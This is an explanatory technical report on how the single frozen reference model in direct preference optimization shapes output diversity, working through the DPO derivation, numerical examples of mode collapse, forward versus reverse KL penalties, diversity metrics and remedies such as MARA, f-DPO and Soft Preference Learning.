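# Single reference models in DPO and the loss of linguistic and knowledge diversity

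## How DPO uses a reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF, the older method, first fits a separate scoring model to the judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO needs no scoring model, but it does need a second language model, the reference model, whose weights stay frozen. The training loss measures how far the model in training, here called the tuned model, has moved from the reference model.

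Most DPO runs use a single reference model. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) and *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) argue that one is too few because it restricts what the tuned model can draw on. Other researchers argue that the reference model preserves variety, and they attribute any loss of variety to the data or earlier stages of training. Both positions rely on the same short piece of mathematics.

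### Output distributions and preference pairs

A language model takes a prompt x and produces an answer y one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The model thus assigns a probability to every possible answer, and these probabilities, which sum to one, form its output distribution. Asked for the name of a long upholstered seat, a model might put 0.6 on "sofa", 0.3 on "couch" and 0.1 on "settee". A user who asks once sees only one of these words and would have to ask many times to see all three. Products of many probabilities become tiny, so papers usually work with log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied.

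A newly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model's weights to make each token of those answers more probable. SFT does not teach the model which of two passable answers is better.

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (for "winning" and "losing"). In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the SFT model writes both answers and a person picks the one they prefer, but developers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models.

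People disagree about such choices. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects. So DPO treats each label as a noisy sign of quality, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y_w is

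p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters: adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

### The objective and its optimum

DPO and RLHF start from the same objective. For each prompt, find the distribution π that maximises

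E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the average reward of the tuned model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers the tuned model produces. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference.

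This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Written out, the objective is the average over π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), it can move inside the logarithm, which leaves the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The denominator does not yet sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), makes it a proper distribution π*, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Nothing in Z(x) depends on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. Hence

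π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Korbak and colleagues interpret this target distribution as the result of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

The seat example shows how the formula behaves. Suppose the annotators lean British, so that "sofa" has reward 0, "couch" 0.1 and "settee" 0.2.

| | sofa | couch | settee |
|---|---|---|---|
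| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Target, β = 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At β = 1, the reference largely determines the target. At β = 0.1, the target is more even than the reference because the annotators happened to favour the rare word. At β = 0.02, nearly all the probability is on one word, although the rewards have not changed and the other two words are also acceptable. Researchers call this concentration on a few of the acceptable answers mode collapse. If all three words had the same reward, the target would equal the reference at every β.

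Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, an answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward. The target's support, meaning the set of answers with non-zero probability, therefore cannot extend beyond the reference's. Real language models rarely assign an exact zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect. If the reference gave the Canadian word "chesterfield" one chance in a million, a reward of 0.2 at β = 0.1 would raise it to about three in a million.

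### From the optimum to the loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels. What remains is the probability of the annotator's choice in terms of two language models and nothing else. Putting the tuned model π_θ in the place of π* and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss for one pair:

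L = −log σ( β [log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))] ).

Training averages this loss over the dataset. Each log-ratio is the trained model's log-probability of an answer minus the reference model's. *RbtAct* (2026), which applies DPO to peer-review comments with the SFT model as a fixed reference, writes the loss in terms of these differences.

When training starts, the tuned model is a copy of the reference, so for any pair of answers both log-probability changes are zero, σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. Suppose that some steps later the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is 0.474. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, because the formula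 uses only the difference between the two changes.

DPO's gradient weights each pair by σ(−margin), so a pair contributes less to the update as its margin grows. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.378 at the later point. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

β also fixes how far the tuned model must travel to fit a given preference. If annotators prefer the chosen answer nine times in ten, the margin that fits is ln 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.5 the two log-probability changes then need to differ by 4.4, at β = 0.1 by 22 and at β = 0.01 by 220. All of this describes an exact fit; how near ordinary training comes to the target distribution is a separate and contested question.

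### Why there is a reference, and which model it is

Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give all the probability to the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that even with good training and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, the optimum would still be a model that repeats one answer, or a few in the case of a tie. They point to a loss of fluency and variety under reward maximisation in tasks from translation to dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues also justify the penalty because it maintains variety and prevents mode collapse. Another reason they give is that a reward learned from a limited set of answers is accurate only for answers like those, so the tuned model should stay near them.

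A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) log π_ref(y).

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model, a measure of spread, so this part favours variety of any kind. The remaining sum favours answers to which the reference already gives high probability. The penalty therefore encourages variety, but mainly among answers the reference already favours, and each side of the dispute can cite one of the two terms. The paper also proves that if the reference gives every output some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that collapse cannot occur. The proof shows that no output's probability falls to zero, but it can still become negligible. In the last row of the table above, "sofa" has a probability of three in ten thousand. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*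 (2026) is more cautious. It attributes the pressure toward collapse to reward maximisation itself, and says the KL penalty counteracts that pressure only when its weight is carefully tuned.

The reference is usually the SFT model from which tuning starts. If the SFT model that produced the preference data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the chosen answers. Starting the tuned model as a copy of its reference keeps early training stable, but the penalty then keeps the tuned model close to the model that developers want to improve, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) points out.

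Earlier projects had commonly set β to 0.1. Liu and his co-authors tuned two 7-billion-parameter models at several values of β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers. The model built on Mistral 7B scored 14.0 at β = 0.1, 16.3 at 0.01 and 12.4 at 0.005. The other, Tulu 2, did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. For both models, the best setting was close to one at which performance broke down. These scores measure the quality of answers, so the β that scores highest may not be the one that best preserves variety.

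"Reference" also has an older meaning in this field that is easy to confuse with its meaning in "reference model". A reference translation is a human translation used as a training example or as a standard for scoring a machine's output, whereas a reference model is a set of frozen weights that supplies probabilities. Liu and colleagues use both senses in one paper, contrasting DPO with SFT's reliance on a "single gold reference", meaning one example answer per prompt. "Reference-free" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a training method with no frozen model in its loss or an evaluation with no human text for comparison.

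### Reverse and forward KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric. DPO's penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the tuned model's outputs:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs:

KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log(π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)).

Reverse and forward KL penalize different departures from the reference. Suppose the reference splits its probability equally between two phrasings and the tuned model has moved to 99% and 1%. The reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the less likely phrasing falls further, to 0.01%, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL rises to 3.91. As that probability approaches zero, the reverse KL never exceeds ln 2, but the forward KL grows without limit. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL more "mode-seeking",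 where a mode is a peak of the distribution, such as one common way of phrasing an answer.

A forward-KL penalty also changes the optimum. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives it, in this report's notation, as β · π_ref(y|x) / (C(x) − r(x, y)), where C(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward appears in the denominator of a fraction instead of in an exponential. In the example of three words for a seat, with β = 0.02, "settee" would receive a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98, and "sofa" would keep 0.06 instead of 0.0003.

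Developers do not always want more spread. In the mathematics training of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reverse KL worked better than forward KL, and the paper says this is probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes SFT as minimising a forward KL too, though in SFT the average runs over the example answers and no reference model is involved.

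### Measures of output diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measures two kinds of output diversity, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Within-prompt diversity is the variety among the 16 answers to a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Across-prompt diversity is the variety in a set containing one answer from each prompt. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question, but different answers to different questions, has low within-prompt diversity and may have high across-prompt diversity. Writing in the same style on every subject lowers across-prompt diversity.

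Entropy, H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x), can be calculated directly from the probabilities. For the seat example, it is 0.90 in the reference, 1.09 in the target at β = 0.1 and 0.10 at β = 0.02. Full answers are too numerous to sum over, so papers usually average the entropy of the next-token probabilities, but a higher average doesn't always mean more useful variety. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three lengths of SFT by entropy and by how many more mathematics problems a model solves with several attempts than with one, which is a rough sign of useful variety. Excessive SFT had the lowest entropy (0.024) and the smallest gain from extra attempts (11.2 points). The lightest SFT had the highest entropy (0.281) but gained 13.7 points, less than the 15.3 points gained by moderate SFT, which had an entropy of 0.184. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*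 also distinguishes token-level diversity from the diversity of finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

Other measures work on the finished text. Distinct n-grams is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For single words, this is in effect the type-token ratio used in linguistics. Longer texts repeat more words and so score lower, which is why Kirk and colleagues use a version that corrects for length. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine translation and a reference translation. Self-BLEU applies it to pairs of answers from the same model, so a high value means low diversity.

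Word counts miss differences in meaning. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked people to write sets of replies to a question about what someone had missed in the first twenty minutes of something. The replies in one set ranged from everything to nothing to a retort, while another set had five differently worded replies that all meant "not much". Human judges could tell such sets apart, but counts of distinct n-grams could not do so reliably. Newer overlap measures have the same limitation. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares two-word sequences in equal-length openings of correct answers only, and still cautions that this does not count different lines of reasoning.

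Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate model such as Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. Tevet and Berant found that such neural measures detect differences in content better than n-gram counts do, but much less well than human judges. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, add that the embedding models were trained on human writing and may behave oddly on machine text.

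They also raise the broader objection that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless. On their programming tasks, an untuned base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran. Their alternative measure counts only valid outputs that differ in meaning. For programs, this means that they run without error and return different results on the same test inputs. For stories, they have to rely on another language model's ratings of quality and similarity. Even a sound measure of this kind does not track an answer's dialect or the facts it draws on, so a model could score well while writing only standard American English.

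## The case that one reference model limits the tuned model

Developers keep releasing open language models of different sizes, trained on different text, but standard DPO compares the tuned model with only one of them. In May 2024, Le and colleagues argued that this limits DPO because it ignores what the other models have learned. They expected a model tuned against several references to reflect the characteristics of each while still satisfying human preferences. In February 2025, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* expanded this criticism into three arguments.

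One argument is that a single reference restricts the knowledge and linguistic patterns available during tuning, much as a language student with only one teacher learns a consistent style but misses other viewpoints. Another is that the tuned model may overfit, reproducing the reference's quirks and deficiencies instead of learning what people in general prefer. Similarly, a translation model trained on one corpus may struggle with dialects or uncommon syntax. The last argument is that existing models excel in different domains and capture different nuances of language, and a single reference leaves most of these strengths unused.

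Le and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for using several references. First, models that do well on different inputs should together make the result more robust. Second, several penalties should restrain the tuned model more firmly, so that it overfits less and exploits fewer errors in the reward. The second reason does not obviously support the complaint that a single reference narrows the tuned model, because firmer restraint could reduce variety.

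The analogies explain why a reference model might be deficient, but not why DPO would pass the deficiency on to the tuned model. A reference model is not a source of lessons, and in most runs it is the tuned model's starting point. A closer comparison would be a student who loses marks for departing from the way she spoke on the first day of term. The translation model struggles with dialects because of its corpus, and would whether or not anyone later tuned it with a penalty.

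Both introductions assert a loss of diversity without measuring it. The February 2025 text is theoretical and has no experiments. Le and colleagues ran experiments, but they measured how well the tuned model separates chosen from rejected answers and how it scores on benchmarks. The two introductions are also not independent, because the sentence about reflecting the characteristics of all the reference models appears in both almost word for word.

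### The handicap of a rare form

The formula for the target distribution supplies the mechanism that the analogies lack. Dividing the target probability of one answer, a, by that of another, b, removes the normalising constant:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β).

In DPO's target distribution, the odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward gap and β. An answer the reference model never produces therefore stays impossible, and a rare one starts at a disadvantage.

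Suppose that a is 100,000 times rarer than b under the reference. Such a ratio is easy to reach because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Five dialect words, each ten times rarer than the standard word, are enough if the choices are independent. In practice, one dialect word makes the next more likely, so it may take more than five. For a to become as likely as b after tuning, the factor must equal 100,000, which requires a reward gap of β · ln(100,000), or about 11.5β. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap into the share of annotators who would have to prefer a.

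| β | Reward gap needed | Share of annotators who must prefer the rare form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.115 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 5.76 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 11.5 | 99.999% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, annotators need to prefer the rarer form by only about three to one to fully offset its lower probability under the reference model. At β = 1, offsetting it would require them to choose the common form only about once in 100,000 comparisons.

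When the preference is weaker, the preferred form stays rare. If 60% of annotators prefer a, then at β = 0.1 the odds of a over b rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the target still produces b some 1,700 times as often. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how DPO training scores answers relative to the reference, while the finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. A model can therefore fit the preference data exactly and still almost never use the form that most annotators prefer. However, the paper also notes that the reference steadies training and limits drift.

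A low probability under the reference model matters more for dialect words than for facts. Annotators who can recognise a correct answer have a reason to prefer it, and if 95% of them do, tuning at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds over the wrong answer by about six trillion. They have no such reason to prefer "settee" to "sofa", and without a reward gap, a word that is 100,000 times rarer in the reference model stays that much rarer at every β.

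### Forms missing from the preference pairs

These calculations assume that annotators have compared the two forms. The DPO loss contains only the log-probabilities of answers in the preference pairs, so it does not directly raise the probability of a form that appears in none of them, even if people would have liked it. That probability may still change because every answer depends on the same weights, but whether it rises or falls is not determined by any annotator's judgement of the form.

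The problem is worst when the reference model generates both responses in each pair, which is how *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* defines preference data. If the form has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in a response, a dataset of 50,000 pairs would contain it about once, even if every prompt allowed for it. Annotators would therefore rarely see the form, so they would have few chances to make it more common by preferring it.

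The same difficulty appears in the paper's error bounds. They include a coverage constant, which limits how many times more probable any answer can be under a model near the reference than under the reference itself. The bound on how far training falls short of the objective's best value is proportional to this constant divided by the number of preference pairs. Raising the form's probability from one in 100,000 to one in two would require a constant of at least 50,000, and doubling the constant doubles the number of pairs needed for the same guarantee. These are upper bounds, so training may need far less data.

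Preference pairs from other sources can include forms that the reference model would hardly ever produce. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, for example, strong models such as GPT-4 often supplied the answers. But the reference is a poor baseline for scoring answers it rarely produces. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), is undefined where the reference gives zero probability and poorly calibrated where it gives very little. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives the same implicit reward as a rise from 5% to 50%, although no user would notice the change in the rarer answer. The paper cites this dependence on the reference as a motive for methods that use no reference and methods that average over several.

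### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, apply a similar argument to opinions. They want a model to reproduce the proportions in which people disagree. For example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. They call a model "preference matching" if it gives each answer the probability exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), where the sum runs over all answers. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, such a model recommends apples and oranges in a 7 to 3 ratio.

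Standard RLHF misses this target even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With two possible answers and β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the annotators' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds, so they match the annotators' odds only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The table applies this formula to an answer that 70% of annotators prefer.

| Reference's share for the preferred answer | Target share, β = 1 | Target share, β = 0.1 |
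|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 99.998% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 98% |

In the bottom row at β = 1, the view of a 70% majority nearly disappears because the reference model hardly ever produced it. Xiao and his co-authors call this extreme case preference collapse. They show that other penalties from the same mathematical family as KL, such as the forward KL, do not remove the bias. The optimum under the forward KL also has the reference's probability as a factor. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the training target is still biased.

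The right-hand column suggests that the reference is not the only cause. At β = 0.1, the 30% minority keeps 0.02% when the reference is evenly split, and only 2% when the reference favours it by 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a low β can cause collapse by itself, but add that it may be useful when the learned reward is inaccurate, because it rescales the reward. If the reward is right, though, most of the narrowing at β = 0.1 comes from amplifying the majority's preference.

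Xiao and his co-authors also checked whether real reference models strongly favor one answer over another. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's share for one of the two answers was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's shares were spread more evenly. They suspect that differences in length cause this, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.5, an answer ten tokens longer is 1,024 times less probable. The result is therefore weak evidence of biased opinions, because a model can express an opinion often even if each of the many long answers that express it is very improbable.

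### Matching regularisation and its critics

Xiao and his co-authors looked for a regulariser R(π) that could replace the KL penalty and make the optimum match preferences exactly. Maximising Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i)), with the probabilities summing to one, gives the condition

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0,

where λ is a constant. In a preference-matching model, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives

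πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0,

and the solution is R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The terms with C₁ and C₂ do not affect the optimum, which leaves −log π. Its average is the entropy of the tuned model. Matching regularisation thus keeps the entropy part of the KL penalty at β = 1 and drops the part that depends on the reference.

Dropping the KL penalty caused trouble, because strings of random tokens vastly outnumber sentences and the reward model is unreliable on such strings. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 when tuned without the penalty and about 7 when tuned with it. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step.) One sample from Llama-2-7B degenerated into a long run of the word "thank".

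Xiao and his co-authors therefore brought the reference back as a filter. In this conditional version, answers whose reference probability reaches a threshold get the −log π term, and all others get the ordinary penalty toward the reference. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, presumably for single tokens, since hardly any whole answer is that probable. A rare form falls below the threshold, so the reference's probability still multiplies its reward. The method can therefore correct the balance between common answers, but it does little for a dialect word with almost no probability under the reference.

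Xiao and his co-authors tested the conditional version on a public preference dataset with 112,000 training examples, measuring the KL divergence between the tuned model's split over two answers and the reward model's split. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, and with OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1 it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. But entropy, a measure of output diversity, was lower than under standard RLHF in all 18 settings they tried. In the Llama run that reached 1.57, entropy was 0.79 instead of 1.05, and the answers were more than twice as long. They suggest that the method may concentrate the model on answers above the threshold. They used reinforcement learning in these experiments and left a DPO version to future work.

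*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites this work but attributes preference collapse to nearly the opposite cause, the lack of a KL penalty, which lets the model collapse onto the highest-reward answer. Xiao and his co-authors prove that result too, but their main claim is that the KL penalty passes the reference model's bias on to the tuned model. The later paper also credits them with showing that collapse affects underrepresented groups most, although their experiments did not compare groups of people.

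Matching preferences without a reference can also erase useful behaviour. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) considers a small model that learns to take actions from a larger teacher, which chooses one of two actions 90% of the time. If the preference data favour each action equally often, the optimum for that part of the training is an even split when the loss has no reference, and the reference's own distribution when it has a fixed one. An even split is the correct result under preference matching, but the paper treats it as a bias because it flattens the teacher's behaviour. According to the paper, adding a reference does not guarantee a good result either, because a frozen copy of the small model may itself make poor use of the software through which it acts.

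## The case that preference data, not the reference model, narrows the output

When annotators like two answers equally, DPO's target distribution keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every β. Only a difference in reward can change that ratio. On this view, critics are wrong to blame the single reference model for the loss of diversity, because the preferences remove variety that the reference model supplied.

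If two wordings of the same answer each have probability 0.5 under the reference model and 60% of annotators prefer the first, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The target odds in favor of the first wording are then 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the target is 60/40, the same as the annotators' split. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, and the target is about 98/2. At β = 0.01 the second wording would appear less than once in 10¹⁷ answers. The reference model gives both wordings equal probability in every case, but the target loses variety as β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference, shrinks.

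Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the general rule for two answers:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β),

where p(y) is the share of annotators who prefer y. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which means that training raises the annotators' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. With an even reference and β = 0.1, an 80% majority ends up with 99.9999% of the answers.

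They argue that the same thing happens with synonyms, and that the model uses one word nearly all the time even though people have no strong preference. The size of the effect depends on β. A 51/49 preference becomes a 60/40 split in the model's output at β = 0.1 and reaches 98/2 only at β = 0.01, while an exact tie stays a tie. But real datasets seldom record exact ties. If indifferent annotators compare two words 100 times, chance alone produces a split of 55 to 45 or wider more than a third of the time, and a model that fits a 55/45 split exactly at β = 0.1 will use one word 88% of the time. *GARDO* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to explain reward hacking in image generators. When the learned reward ranks the worse of two equally probable outputs higher, the optimal model produces the worse one more often.

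### Collapse in the target distribution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that models lose variety even when training goes right, and not only when it goes wrong, say by settling on the first good answer found. As in the derivation of DPO, every improvement in the objective moves the model closer to the target distribution, so a perfect optimiser would finish with exactly as much variety as the target has. The reward, the reference model, the type of penalty and β determine the target's shape.

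To find the shape of the target distribution, GX-Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities it gives to two answers, as in the earlier calculation for rare words. If the reference gives both answers the same probability, the ratio is exp((r(a) − r(b))/β), so when β is small, a small difference in reward becomes a large ratio of probabilities. They mention β = 0.001 as an example of weak regularisation. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.01 makes one answer about 22,000 times more probable than the other. Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus, which uses no reference model, doesn't solve this problem because the ratio still grows exponentially with the reward gap.

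Equal rewards are common in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to everything else. They leave the reference's proportions unchanged. If one correct proof is 99 times as likely as another under the reference, it is also 99 times as likely under the target, whatever β is. So equal rewards concentrate the target only where the reference was already concentrated, and on this point GX-Chen and colleagues agree with the critics.

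Their remedy changes the rewards. Two answers are equally probable in the target when

r(a) + β log π_ref(a) = r(b) + β log π_ref(b).

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, enforces this equality among all answers that count as good. It takes as its anchor a good answer z to which the reference gives high probability, and raises the reward of any other good answer y to

r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

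Bad answers keep their original rewards. In the two-proof example, where each proof has a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the rarer proof gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 99, or about 0.46. Both proofs then have equal probability under the target. Where there are no good answers, the target stays close to the reference.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. The version published at ICLR in 2026 reports better diversity and performance with either direction of KL, where the unmodified objective failed with both. MARA keeps the single reference model, so the gain did not require a second one. But it works by cancelling differences in the probability the reference model gives to good answers, which would be pointless if those differences did no harm. It also discards information about annotators' preferences.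 If annotators prefer one wording to another 60/40 and both count as good, the trained model would produce them 50/50. MARA is also a reinforcement learning method that adds a bonus to the reward, and DPO has no explicit reward to add it to.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related correction that divides each outcome's reward by the probability the model currently gives it, so the reward shrinks as the outcome becomes more likely. The paper argues that the KL penalty is then no longer needed to counteract collapse and only controls how close the model stays to its reference.

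### Forward KL as a remedy

Before this work, the usual suspect was the direction of the KL divergence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, blamed the loss of diversity on the mode-seeking character of reverse KL, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues cited earlier findings that RLHF under a reverse-KL penalty leaves models with a limited range of political views. Their method, f-DPO, lets developers choose the penalty from a family of f-divergences, each defined by a convex function f:

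D_f(π, π_ref) = E_{π_ref}[f(π/π_ref)].

Reverse KL corresponds to f(u) = u log u, and forward KL to f(u) = −log u. Intermediate choices include the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the α-divergences.

The difficulty was the normalising constant, which cancels in ordinary DPO but which a naive derivation for other divergences leaves inside a function where it cannot cancel. Wang and colleagues proved that for a large class of divergences the reward can nevertheless take the form

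r(x, y) = β f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + constant,

provided that the reference gives every answer some probability, f′ is invertible and f′ is undefined at zero. The constant then drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u, so the margin in the loss changes from a difference of log-ratios to

β [π_ref(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_l|x) − π_ref(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)].

They report that the choice of divergence affects how the tuned model trades off reward against diversity. Applying their formula to the 60/40 example shows how much forward KL should help in principle.

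| β | Less popular wording, reverse KL | Less popular wording, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 1.2% |

Forward KL narrows the output much more slowly than reverse KL. At low β, the share of the less popular wording shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially under reverse KL. A developer who wants a 60/40 split still needs β near 1 in both cases. When rewards are equal, forward KL keeps the reference model's proportions, so it doesn't raise the share of the rarer of two correct proofs.

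GX-Chen and colleagues explain why people tend to overrate the effect of forward KL on coverage. Minimising the forward KL to a fixed target makes a model cover all of the target's modes. Adding a forward-KL penalty towards the reference instead produces a new target, which may itself be concentrated, and the gradient of the penalised objective is not a forward-KL gradient. In their account, coverage depends mainly on β and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

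Other researchers still consider the divergence important. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call a well-chosen divergence a powerful tool for more diverse reasoning models. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, presented at ICML, traces the collapse of reasoning models to reverse KL and replaces it with an approximation to forward KL. But that method builds a target distribution over a group of sampled solutions and then fits the model to it. GX-Chen and colleagues object to forward KL as a penalty towards the reference, so the two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest.

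### Separate weights for spread and for closeness

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty itself, because a single coefficient weights both its entropy term and its cross-entropy term, the part that favours answers already probable under the reference. Lowering β to let the model follow the annotators weakens both at once. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each term its own weight:

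E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref),

where H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y). The solution for two answers becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p(y)^(1/α).

SPL reduces to ordinary DPO when α = β. Setting α = 1 removes the amplification of preferences, whatever the value of β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the matching regularisation of Xiao and colleagues, which produced gibberish when they used it alone. SPL avoids that setting by keeping some weight on the reference model.

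If 60% of annotators prefer a form that is 100,000 times rarer than its rival in the reference model, DPO at β = 0.1 leaves it about 1,700 times rarer. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, SPL uses only the tenth root of the reference's ratio, about 3.2, so the form would appear 32% of the time. The same flattening also makes ungrammatical text more likely. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best at values of α between β and 1, and that quality fell at high α.

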